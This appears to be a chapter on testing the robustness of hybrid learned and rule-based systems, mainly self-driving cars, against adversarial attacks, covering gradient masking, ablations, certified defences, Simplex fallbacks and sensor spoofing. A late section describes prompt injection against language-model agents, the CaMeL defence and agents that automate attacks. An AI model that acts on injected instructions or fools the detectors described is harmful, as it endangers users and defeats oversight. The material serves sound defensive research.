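Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. In a hybrid system, some of them can also have harmless explanations.

One-step attacks shouldn't beat iterative ones, since many small steps can reach any point that one large step can. If they do, the small steps have probably stopped in a dip or on a flat stretch that the large step crosses. In a hybrid system, a rule that reacts to extreme values can also cause this result. Against the toy car that brakes after a sudden drop in the score, a two-frame attack works if it ends at 0.43 but makes the car brake if it ends at 0.18. An iterative attack that keeps lowering the score can therefore move past an input that works and end on one that doesn't. The tester should run the complete system at every step and keep any input that works.

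Black-box attacks shouldn't beat white-box ones, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. When one does in a hybrid system, the gradient often covers only part of the pipeline. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks on each input as well as on average. Gradient-free search should rarely succeed where the gradient-based attack fails, and the exceptions may have something in common. If the tracker loses an object in all of them, for example, the tester knows that the tracking step needs a better approximation. Both attacks must be allowed the same changes, because comparing a search that moves other cars with an attack that alters pixels reveals little.

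An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed against an image classifier, because it can replace the picture with one of something else. Some hybrid systems, however, can resist even an unlimited attack. If a car brakes whenever its camera or its radar detects an obstacle, changing only the camera images can't stop it from braking for an obstacle the radar detects. The toy car with the sudden-drop rule also resists every one-frame attack, whatever its size. The tester should first try to build a harmful input by hand, such as a recording of an empty road. If that input causes a crash but the unlimited attack can't find any input that does, the attack is faulty.

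If random sampling finds even one harmful input that a gradient attack misses, that is enough to show gradient masking. In the original toy system with ε = 0.6, PGD through the braking threshold never succeeds from the unaltered input, however many steps it takes. Random sampling succeeds once in 64 tries on average, so 300 samples have a 99% chance of finding at least one harmful input.

Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 samples or more. At 30 seconds per run in a driving simulator, that would take about 35 days, so it may only be practical for single components. Failing to find a successful attack is weak evidence of robustness when there are many inputs, as in the version of the toy system with 100 sensor readings.

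Finally, a larger budget should help an attack, since it includes every change that a smaller one allows. PGD through the toy car's threshold fails at ε = 0.4, 0.6 and 1, whereas an attack on the detector's score fails at 0.4 and succeeds at the other two. A flat stretch in the success rate can be genuine, because rounding to the nearest 0.25 makes the toy car safe at 0.6 and unsafe at 0.63. But a clear fall means that the search has become worse, as it did when AdvSim caused fewer collisions with five vehicles than with two.

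Carlini and colleagues also check whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the number of steps; if it has, the success rate shouldn't rise. White-box attacks on images usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

### Taking the pipeline apart

Carlini and colleagues also recommend removing a system's defences and attacking what remains. If it still looks robust, a step that nobody intended as a defence is probably blocking the attack. In a hybrid system, the tester can switch off one rule-based module at a time and repeat the search for adversarial inputs on each version. Reusing inputs from an earlier search isn't enough, because the attack optimised them for a different system.

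If the attack's success rate rises sharply when a module is switched off, the module was either protecting the system or hiding the gradient. If the rate doesn't change, the module may still matter, because another module may do the same job. With two emergency brakes, for example, either one can stop the car when the other is off, so the tester should also switch off modules in pairs. Some modules, such as Apollo's gridding code, can't be removed, but the tester can replace them with smooth versions.

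Another test gives the attacker full control of a module's input and ignores the components before it. In the toy system, the attacker would set the score directly. Any score below 0.5 keeps the car from braking, so the threshold offers no protection, and the system's robustness depends on how low the attacker can push the detector's score. Sadeghi and colleagues tested planners this way when searching for perception errors that cause crashes.

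Assuming that the attacker has ideal control over the network's outputs overstates the danger, since the network may never produce the outputs the attacker chose. But if an exhaustive search finds no harmful input to a module, no attack through that input can succeed. An attack could still succeed if data reaches the later code by another route.

### Reading a table of results

The figures below are invented and describe a car with a detector, a tracker, a planner and a safety filter. The planner and the filter both rely on the tracker's list of objects, and the filter brakes if the planned path would hit anything on that list. The attacker alters camera images. To get a gradient, the tester replaced the tracker with a smooth approximation.

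| Test | Crashes in 100 scenes (invented) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0 |
| PGD, run on the system with the smooth copy | 71 |
| The same inputs, run on the real system | 3 |
| PGD with twice the budget, real system | 3 |
| Gradient-free search with the original budget, real system | 14 |
| PGD with the tracker switched off | 64 |
| PGD with the safety filter switched off | 4 |
| Ideal control of the detector's output | 88 |
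| Ideal control of the planned path | 2 |

A careless report would give the 3% from the third line and call the car robust. The rest of the table contradicts this:

- The car has no crashes without an attack, so the attacks caused all the others.
- PGD causes 71 crashes on the copy but only 3 on the real system. The copy and the real tracker must differ on the inputs that the search favours.
- Doubling the budget doesn't help, which is one of the warning signs.
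- Gradient-free search causes 14 crashes with the original budget, so PGD has missed harmful inputs.
- With the tracker off, PGD causes 64 crashes. It can fool the detector, so the difficulty lies in the tracker or its copy.
- Switching off the safety filter adds one crash, which makes the filter look useless.
- With ideal control of the detector's output, the attacker beats the tracker in 88 scenes. This doesn't show that altered images could produce those outputs.
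- With ideal control of the planned path, the attacker causes only 2 crashes, so the filter does stop bad paths. But an attack that hides an object from the tracker hides it from the filter too.

Suppose two of PGD's three crashes happened in scenes where the gradient-free search also succeeded. Together, the attacks then succeeded in 15 different scenes, and the tester should report that at least 15% are vulnerable. The tester should next find out where the copy's output differs from the tracker's, or switch to BPDA.

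### Indicators of attack failure

Software can automate some of this diagnosis. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six checks on a gradient-based attack and suggests a remedy for each.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is exactly zero or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average over random draws |
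| Silent success | The attack finds a harmful input but returns a later, harmless one | Keep the best input |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps provide at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The input fools the copy but not the real system | Build a better copy and include every component in the loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

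Silent success came from how PGD was implemented. Pintor and colleagues found that in the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks, PGD returned its last input whether or not that input fooled the model.

They applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. In the original evaluations, the defences kept between 32% and 95% accuracy. After the researchers fixed the problems the indicators revealed, none kept more than 9%. As a control, they ran PGD on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator fired for either.

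One of the seven resembles a small hybrid system, because it compresses each image as a JPEG before passing it to a network. The original test attacked the network without the compression. For 78% of the images, the attack fooled the network but not the complete system, and this triggered the transfer-failure indicator. Pintor and colleagues then used BPDA to approximate both the compression and a layer that distorts the network's confidence scores. They also changed the loss to favour confident errors, and accuracy fell from 74% to 1%.

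The indicators can miss an incomplete gradient, such as the one that left out REIN-EAD's camera movements, because it may be neither zero nor unstable. A triggered indicator also doesn't prove a weakness. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for each of six other classifiers. Their published accuracy may therefore be too high, but Pintor and colleagues didn't find stronger attacks on them.

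### Planting a known weakness

Zimmermann and colleagues check an attack by giving it a problem with a known solution. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
2. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and others at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to give the two groups different labels. The original image belongs to the inner group, so every point at the edge is now an adversarial example.
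4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The researchers also run a random search with about the same number of queries. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy.

The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test. In one case, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time because part of the network kept changing during the evaluation. Fixing this error and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100%, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

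Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, much as a safety filter rejects dangerous commands. Zimmermann and colleagues check attacks on these defences with two tests. The attack must find a planted input that the detector accepts in the first test, and one that it rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the first test by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both. For one such defence, the original attack scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%. A tester could apply the same idea to a car by running the attack with the goal of triggering the safety filter.

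Planting a weakness in the rules is often easier than retraining a network. With ε = 0.4, the toy car is safe because the attacker can't push the score below 0.57. If the tester raises the braking threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the allowed input (0.6, 0.9) stops the car from braking. Random sampling then finds a harmful input about once in 230 tries, and an attack on the detector's score finds one in a single step. PGD through the threshold, started from the unaltered input, still fails. Its earlier failure at ε = 0.4 was therefore no evidence that the original car was safe, even though it was.

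Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, since two flawed evaluations passed. One passed because the test was too easy. In the other, the attack worked properly, but the researchers had given it the classifier's predictions instead of the correct labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes.

### Attacks written by language models

An adaptive attack usually takes an expert's time, but language models are making it easier to try one. In the July 2025 edition of the AutoAdvExBench benchmark, by Carlini and colleagues, the best combination of agents broke 37% of defences in real research code and 87% of those written as exercises. A single agent using the model Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and 79%. These figures are more than a year old, and newer models probably do better.

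In the March edition, the best agent got 31 of 51 real defence implementations running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. It broke 11, meaning it cut accuracy to less than half its normal level. When an agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a non-differentiable step with no obvious substitute. In one case, a model replaced such a step's gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which gave no useful direction. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

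Hybrid systems contain many non-differentiable steps and a lot of old code, so an agent's failure to break one is weak evidence that the system is robust. But a tester has little reason to skip these attempts, because they cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Attempts that involve running a driving simulator would cost more.

Work on language models supports the same conclusion. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human experts still routinely succeed where existing automated attacks fail.

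### What a guarantee can offer

Better attacks can lower an estimate of robustness, but they can't prove that no harmful input exists. A solver can prove this for a small set of rules, but Carlini and colleagues note that verifying neural networks is often computationally intractable, even at modest sizes.

Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the system as a black box. It adds random noise to the input, runs the system many times and takes the most common output. It needs no derivatives, so the system may contain any number of thresholds and branches. Its robustness guarantee applies to the most common output, not to a single run of the original system.

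Suppose the system either brakes or doesn't. The noise added to each input number is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the system brakes with probability p, which is greater than one half. The majority vote is then certain to remain "brake" for any change to the input shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.91) is about 1.34, because a standard normal variable is below 1.34 with probability 0.91.

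The formula comes from a worst case. Changing the input moves the cloud of noisy inputs. Among all braking regions that contain a share p of the cloud, the one that loses its share fastest has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. After a change of length r, this region still contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which falls to one half when r = R. Any other region that starts with share p keeps at least as much.

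In the toy system with σ = 0.5, the car brakes for about 91% of the noisy inputs around (1, 0.5), so R is about 0.67. A tester has to estimate p from a sample. If the car brakes in 910 of 1,000 runs, p is at least 0.879 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.58. A budget of ε = 0.4 on each of the two inputs allows a change of length 0.4·√2, or 0.57, so the guarantee covers it. A budget of 0.6 allows a length of 0.85, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and a harmful input exists within that budget.

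This takes a lot of computation. A car that takes 20 pictures a second and uses 1,000 runs for each picture would need 20,000 runs a second. More runs also bring diminishing returns. Even if every run gives the same answer, 1,000 runs certify a radius of at most 2.46σ at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 runs certify at most 3.81σ.

The certified budgets are small for images. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, 100,000 unanimous runs at σ = 0.5, which is already heavy noise, give a radius of 1.9. That covers a change of only about 1.25/255 to every value. Attack studies commonly allow a change of 8/255 to every value, which has a length of 12.2. More noise would increase the radius if the answers stayed the same, but it would also make the picture harder to recognise. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defences with guarantees were still less robust than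 adversarial training.

Each guarantee also covers only one starting input, but a car makes a long series of decisions, and each affects what its camera sees next. A tester could treat a whole simulated drive as one run and add noise throughout, but the radius would then have to cover the changes in all frames together. If the changes were spread equally over 100 frames, each frame would get a tenth of the radius. The standard formula also assumes that the attacker fixes these changes in advance instead of reacting to the car. A real car drives the road once, but the guarantee would apply to a majority vote over many drives.

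### What a robustness report must state

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether a better attack might have succeeded. For a hybrid system, the report should state:

- what the attacker wants, knows and can change, the perturbation budget, and which outcome counts as harm
- the exact version of the system, including which rule-based modules were running and their thresholds
- how the system performs without an attack, including how often it brakes unnecessarily, because a car that never moves can't be made to crash into anything
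- how the attack handled each non-differentiable step, with the loss, the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts
- success rates on both the copy and the real system, if the attack used a copy
- results for several budgets, including a very large one, and for random and gradient-free searches
- results with each module switched off and with ideal control of each module's input
- whether the attack could find a planted weakness
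- the share of scenes in which at least one attack succeeded, since an average for each attack can hide scenes that only one of them broke
- the number of scenes, because even no crashes in 100 independent scenes is compatible with a true rate of 3% under the same attack

Carlini and colleagues prefer a few different, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones. They also ask researchers to release the code and the trained weights, with a simple command that runs the complete system on a given input. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as evaluating their security.

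## What rule-based modules add to robustness

A rule can change the result of an attack in three ways. It can block the gradient, so a gradient-based search fails even though harmful inputs still exist. It can prevent harmful outcomes, so inputs that used to cause a crash no longer do. It can also create new harmful outcomes, such as an emergency stop on a clear road.

A rule-based module gives lasting protection only if it removes harmful outcomes. Hiding the gradient helps only until an attacker finds another way to search, as happened with most of the 2018 defences that relied on obfuscated gradients.

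One module can have several effects. Rounding the toy system's inputs to the nearest 0.25 removes the gradient, but it also makes the car safe at a budget of 0.6. UniAD's collision optimiser prevented many crashes with stationary objects and pushed some good plans off the road. A tester therefore has to judge a rule separately for each harmful outcome.

Rules that clean the camera image have prevented few harmful outcomes in driving. Sato and colleagues tested five of them against their road patch attack, including JPEG compression and blurring. At settings that left normal driving intact in every scenario, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. Bouzidi and colleagues tested colour changes, smoothing and random noise. Smoothing cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 44.3% to 27.2%, but no method changed the rate for any of the three GTRS planners by more than four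 percentage points. Bouzidi and colleagues appear to have computed the perturbations without these defences in place, so an adaptive attack might undo some of DiffusionDrive's improvement.

### Three conditions for protection

A rule protects against a harmful outcome if it meets three conditions:

- It uses information that the attacker can't change.
- It covers the harmful outcome in every situation where that outcome can occur.
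- It acts on the final output, early enough to matter, and no later step undoes it.

The toy car brakes if its camera-based detector returns a score of at least 0.5. Suppose the developers add a radar and a second rule that makes the car brake for any object within 15 metres. The car travels at 10 m/s and slows at 5 m/s² when it brakes, so it needs v²/2a, or 10 metres, to stop.

When an obstacle is 12 metres ahead, an attacker who controls only the camera can lower the score to 0.43 with a budget of 0.6, and further with a larger budget. But the radar still measures 12 metres, so the car brakes whatever the camera shows. This follows from the code without searching for an attack, so gradient masking can't explain why the attack fails.

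The first condition no longer holds if the attacker also controls the radar. The attacker can then add slightly more than 3 metres to the radar's reading. Combined with the same camera attack, this keeps both rules from triggering, and the car hits the obstacle.

The second condition depends on speed. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so a rule that triggers 15 metres from the obstacle is too late. If the attacker has blinded the camera, the car hits the obstacle at almost 9 metres per second. The third condition fails if later code delays the brakes for a second to make the ride more comfortable. Even at the original speed, the car then covers 10 of the 15 metres before it starts to slow.

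The radar rule also creates a new way to stop the car. On a clear road, an attacker who makes the radar report an object at 14 metres causes an emergency stop without touching the camera. How the code combines the sensors determines which attacks become harder:

| The car brakes if an obstacle appears to | To prevent braking, the attacker must fool | To force braking, the attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
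| Either of two sensors | Both | Either one |
| Both of two sensors | Either one | Both |
| At least two of three sensors | Any two | Any two |

Extra sensors don't give this protection if a network determines how they are combined. When Bouzidi and colleagues altered only the left camera image of DiffusionDrive, the collision rate rose from 0.9% to 41.2%, almost as high as when they altered only the front image. The planner still had correct images from the front and right cameras, but nothing in its design prevented the left image from dominating the decision.

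### When the attacker controls every sensor

Developers sometimes add an anomaly detector to look for signs of tampering in the sensor data. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) showed in *Resiliency of Perception-Based Controllers Against Attacks* that such a detector can fail, however well designed, if the attacker controls all the data it uses.

Their attacker knows how the vehicle moves and can replace both the camera images and the other sensor readings. The attack supplies the data that the vehicle would receive from a slightly different position. If x is the true state and s a small offset, the controller receives data for the false state x − s and steers that state back to normal. The attacker updates the offset at each step:

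sₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) − f(xₜ − sₜ)

Here f describes how the vehicle moves without steering corrections. Suppose its distance from the lane centre then grows by 20% per step, so f(x) = 1.2x. The offset also grows by 20% per step, so 1 centimetre becomes 2.4 metres after 30 steps, while the data still show a car near the centre of its lane.

Khazraei and colleagues measure how stealthy the attack is by adding the detector's false-alarm probability to its probability of missing the attack. Random guessing gives a total of 1, and a useful detector gives less. They prove that, under certain conditions, no detector can do much better than guessing. If the attacker can estimate the vehicle's true state accurately enough, they can make the chance of avoiding detection as close to certain as they like.

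A better controller can make this attack harder to detect, because it quickly corrects the small initial shift in the false data. But the attack does damage only if the system drifts away from its normal state when left alone. With f(x) = 0.8x, the attack would fade as the offset shrank.

A safety filter that uses only the falsified data has the same weakness as the detector, since the false state looks safe. One trustworthy position sensor could reveal the growing offset. Sato and colleagues suggest a similar check for lane centring, in which the car compares the lane lines it detects with a detailed map. They also note that the lines and the map can disagree without an attack, because the car's estimate of its own position is imperfect. A strict check would therefore cause false alarms.

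### Traffic signs that cars store

Some commercial cars have a rule that makes one kind of attack harder and another easier. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found this rule when they tested four recent cars from popular brands in the United States for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They didn't reveal which car gave which result.

The researchers printed patterns designed to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from a detector. Because the cars' software was secret, they optimised each of the three attacks from the earlier stop-sign study (RP₂, SIB and FTE) against two public detectors. They then drove each car past the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, so the tests measured what the dashboard showed, not how the car drove.

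Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. The researchers tested each combination three times. Two combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, succeeded every time, and the other 28 failed every time. The average success rate was 6.7%, compared with 51.6% when the original studies transferred their attacks to academic detectors.

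To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues parked each car and showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds. They hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, then drove past where it had been. In every trial, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the car stores the sign until it passes the sign's position. An ordinary tracker usually drops a missing object within about three seconds.

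Spatial memorisation means that an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to hide it during the whole approach, since one brief detection is enough to store it. An attacker who wants a false sign to appear needs only one brief success. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m intervals, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack fools the detector with probability fᵢ in interval i, the success rates for the whole system are:

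hiding: f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 0.5 probability of success in each of five intervals, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing succeeds 97% of the time. The average success rate over frames is 50% for both.

The researchers measured how often each attack fooled a detector at different distances from a printed sign and put the results into the formulas. The first three rows below show white-box attacks, each tested on the detector it was built for. The last row averages all three attacks over six other detectors.

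| Hiding attack | Average over distances | Estimate with spatial memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred | 39.1% | 12.6% |

RP₂ hid the sign in almost every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would very probably detect and store it. SIB also has a version that makes a false stop sign appear. Averaged over distances, this version looked weaker than the hiding version, but with spatial memorisation its estimated success rate was 87.6%, about twice the hiding version's. The estimate was 64.2% when the attack was transferred to other detectors. Wang and colleagues didn't test this version on the commercial cars.

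These estimates depend heavily on how long a car must detect a sign before storing it. The experiments showed that one second is enough, but they did not test whether a shorter time would do, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 to 1 second. At 25 miles per hour, a 30-metre approach contains about 2.7 one-second intervals or 54 intervals of 0.05 seconds. An attack that fools the detector 90% of the time would hide the sign in 75% of approaches with one-second intervals, but in 0.4% with 0.05-second intervals. The formulas also treat the intervals as independent, which understates the success rate of hiding attacks when successive frames look alike.

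Spatial memorisation can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the real cars. The car without it was never fooled in 18 runs, and the only car that was fooled had it. The attacks may have transferred badly to unfamiliar detectors. The low test speed also helped the cars, because covering 30 metres takes more than 13 seconds at 5 miles per hour, five times as long as at 25. An attack that failed three times out of three could still have a true success rate of 63%, so the tests don't prove that any single combination is safe.

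The rule prevents a harmful outcome if the detector gets at least one clear view of the sign. It doesn't fully meet the first condition, because it relies on the same camera that the attacker is trying to fool. An attack that works at every distance would defeat it. The rule also makes a false sign last longer.

### Why emergency braking did not stop the lane-centring attack

A real-car test by Sato and colleagues shows that protective rules can fail. OpenPilot steered a Toyota Camry at about 28 miles per hour past cardboard boxes just outside its lane, while an injected attack replaced the lane detector's output. The car hit the boxes ten times, five times with its front and five times with its side. In ten drives without the attack, it never touched them.

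| Feature | What happened in the ten attacked drives | Condition that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | It never triggered | Unchanged information: it used the lane detector under attack |
| Adaptive cruise control | It took no action | Coverage: it found no vehicle ahead to follow |
| Forward collision warning | It triggered five times, on average 0.46 seconds before impact | Final output: it only warned the driver, and too late |
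| Automatic emergency braking | It never triggered | Coverage: it apparently brakes only when a crash is almost certain |

The emergency brake came with the car and didn't depend on OpenPilot's lane detector, so the attack didn't affect its inputs. It could also have slowed the car without the driver's help. Sato and colleagues explain that it failed because its trigger didn't cover this kind of crash, based on the car's manual, which says that the brake operates only when a collision is extremely likely.

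Braking at the moment of the collision warning would have been too late. The car covers about 5.8 metres in 0.46 seconds, but needs almost 10 metres to stop even when braking at 8 m/s². The boxes stood outside the lane, so the car was heading for them only after the attack had steered it off course. To prevent the crash, a rule would have had to use lane information from another source and react when the car left its lane.

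A late trigger avoids unnecessary stops in normal traffic, so the manufacturer had a reason to choose it. The boxes may also have made the brake look worse than it is, since a system tuned to recognise vehicles and pedestrians may ignore cardboard. Without a run in which the car steered towards a real vehicle, we can't tell whether the late trigger or the cardboard explains the result.

### A verified controller as a fallback

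The Simplex architecture can guarantee that a system stays safe whatever its learned controller does. It pairs the learned controller with a simpler one that the developers have proved safe, and uses a rule to switch between them. The learned controller normally runs the system because it performs better, and the simpler one takes over when necessary.

A state is recoverable if the simple controller could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. At each control step, the switching rule checks the learned controller's proposed command and switches to the simple controller if that command could make the system unsafe during the step or leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end.

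If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe. A command that passes the check leads to another recoverable state, and if a command fails, the simple controller takes over from the current state, which is still recoverable. The proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker has access to that controller's gradient.

For the toy car, a state is recoverable if the gap ahead is at least the braking distance, which is 10 metres at a speed of 10 metres per second. Suppose the rule runs every 0.1 seconds and the network proposes keeping that speed. From a gap of 12 metres, the car would have 11 metres left after the step, so the rule lets it continue. From 10.8 metres, it would have only 9.8 metres left, so the simple controller brakes at once and the car stops 0.8 metres from the obstacle.

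Larger systems need a more general test. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy et al., 2022) uses a barrier certificate, a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and can't fall below zero while the simple controller is running. For the toy car, h is the gap minus the braking distance. The switching rule estimates h one step ahead, subtracts the largest possible estimation error, and switches to the simple controller if the result is zero or less. It also switches near the edge of the range in which the error bound holds.

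In a test on a small power grid with solar panels, a neural network controlled the voltage, which had to stay within 3% of its normal value. A gradient-based attack started from 100,000 states in each of three grid set-ups and found 19 states in which the network would give a dangerous command. The voltage left its safe range in all 19 cases when the network ran alone and in none when a switching rule was active.

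The attack was simple, so finding only 19 adversarial states doesn't show that the network was robust. The network's robustness matters little for the guarantee, which covers every command the network could give. But the guarantee requires a correct model of the grid and correct measurements of its state. The simulations appear to have started in the adversarial states themselves, so the switching rule received true data. If an attacker could falsify the measurements, the guarantee would no longer hold. It also covers only the voltage limits, so it would not prevent other kinds of damage.

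### Forcing needless takeovers

An attacker can trigger the fallback when it isn't needed. In the toy car example, the real gap is 12 metres and the rule would let the car continue. If the attacker makes the sensor report 10.9 metres, the rule predicts a gap of 9.9 metres after the next step and stops the car. The attacker only has to change the reading by 1.1 metres and doesn't have to fool the network. The guarantee still holds, because the car never hits the obstacle ahead, but a vehicle behind might hit the car.

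In the grid study, a forced takeover by the simple controller would mainly reduce performance. In the first grid set-up, the simple controller took 102 milliseconds on average to bring the voltage close to its target, compared with 68 for the network. The voltage then stayed about four times as far from the target as it did under the network. In other systems, the simple controller may be much worse than the learned one, and repeated takeovers would do more harm there.

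Damare and colleagues return control to the network only when another switch seems unlikely within the next m steps. A larger m prevents rapid switching back and forth but makes each forced takeover last longer. In the first set-up, takeovers lasted 7 steps on average with m = 2 and 16 with m = 4.

The network in this system also retrains itself while the simple controller is in control. With m = 3 or 4, the retrained networks withstood all the adversarial states the attack had found, but the researchers didn't report a new search against them. Retraining gives an attacker who can trigger takeovers some influence over what the network learns.

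A tester should therefore run two attacks on any system with a fallback: one to cause the outcome that the fallback prevents, and one to trigger the fallback when nothing is wrong. Apollo's car freezing at a green light shows that the second attack can succeed without causing a crash or breaking a safety rule.

### Adding logical knowledge to a classifier

Logical rules can also connect several networks instead of checking a finished plan. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) used rules to link a road-sign classifier to models that recognise simpler properties. For example, a stop sign has eight sides, so a round sign can't be a stop sign.

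A simplified version uses three networks, one for the type of sign, one for its shape and one for its text. The system reports a stop sign if the outputs of at least two networks are consistent with one. Suppose an attack on the first network fools it 70% of the time and also fools each of the others 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, the attack fools at least two networks 38% of the time, so the rule cuts the attack's success rate almost in half.

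An adaptive attacker would target all three networks at once. If the success rate fell to 60% against the first network but rose to 60% against the other two, the attack would fool at least two of the three 65% of the time, and most of the apparent protection would disappear. All three networks use the same image, so the rule doesn't meet the first condition. A shape measurement from LiDAR would be harder to change with a printed pattern.

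Randomised smoothing can certify a pipeline of this kind, but only against small changes. Turning a square of 50 by 50 pixels from black to white in all three colour channels is a change of length √7,500, or about 87, far beyond the certified radius of 1.9 in the earlier image example. A certificate for faint noise is therefore almost no evidence that the pipeline can withstand a sticker on a sign.

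### Fixed code around a language-model agent

The three conditions also apply outside vehicles and power grids, for example to language-model agents. An agent can read emails, open files and send messages for its user. It is most vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. A second model that screens this text for suspicious instructions can also be fooled, because the attacker controls what that model reads too.

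CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, limits the damage with ordinary code. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's latest email:

1. One language model turns the user's request into a short program. It never reads the email, so hidden instructions can't change the program.
2. A second language model extracts the address from the email. It can't send messages or use any other tool.
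3. An interpreter, which is fixed code, runs the program and records where every piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. If the policy forbids sending the report to an address from an untrusted email, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

An attacker can still fool the second model into returning the wrong address. But the policy check doesn't depend on that model's judgement, because the interpreter records that the address came from the email. The attacker can't change this record, and the check comes immediately before the action, so the first and third conditions hold.

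The second condition holds only for harm that the policy covers. If the user asks for a summary of the email, the attacker can still make the summary false, because this involves no forbidden action. People also have to write the policies, and if a policy requires approval too often, users may start clicking "yes" without reading. An attacker could trigger these requests deliberately, just as an attacker could trigger a needless takeover.

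CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's restrictions lowered the completion rate by seven percentage points on tasks that the benchmark's designers chose. The drop could be larger for work in which untrusted text legitimately has to determine what the agent does next.

### The dispute over safety filters in driving

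Autonomous driving researchers disagree about how much a planner should rely on rules. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked four planners that had no safety filter. They recommend fixed checks of the path's geometry and the car's physical limits, because an attack that fools the rest of the network can also fool a learned safety score.

The case against rules is strongest when they choose the whole path, as in PDM-Closed. Distelzweig and colleagues also tested PDM-Closed in traffic that ranged from cautious to aggressive. The table gives scores out of 100 on their 1,000 highly interactive scenes.

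| Surrounding traffic | PDM-Closed | Learned policy | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 16.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| Normal | 29.6 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Aggressive | 34.0 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Copies of the learned policy | 29.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |

The combination uses the learned policy only when every rule-based proposal scores zero. It had the highest score in 15 of 16 comparisons across these scenes and a random set. The exception was in traffic made up of copies of the learned policy, the conditions that policy had trained in. So rules that performed poorly alone still improved the learned policy in unfamiliar traffic.

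Part of this gain may come from the scoring, because when the learned policy is in control, the combination rates the policy's proposed actions with the benchmark's own formula and so optimises the metric used for the comparison. The test also had no adversarial traffic. The scores show that rules can help a planner cope with variety, but robustness to an attacker needs a separate test.

A filter can also cause harm if its checks are too narrow. UniAD's optimiser, for example, avoided obstacles but did not account for the edge of the road. Checking for both would avoid this fault, but each added check adds another condition that can trigger an intervention, and developers may respond by making the filter intervene later, as the Camry's manufacturer apparently did.

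The filter that Bouzidi and colleagues recommend would not necessarily stop their own attack. If the altered image makes the planner choose a bad path but the system still detects the car ahead, the filter would reject the path. If the image also hides the car from the filter, the path will look safe. To catch that case, the filter would need a list of objects from radar, LiDAR or another source that the attacker doesn't control.

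No published work appears to test the same learned driving planner with and without a safety filter, using an attack adapted to each version. Bouzidi and colleagues tested only defences that change the camera images. *NeuroNCAP* compared UniAD with and without its optimiser, but in scripted crashes, not under attacks designed around the optimiser. Sato and colleagues kept emergency braking on in every attacked drive, so they had no comparison without it. Damare and colleagues came closest, but they studied voltage control in a power grid and didn't design their attack to deceive the switching rule.

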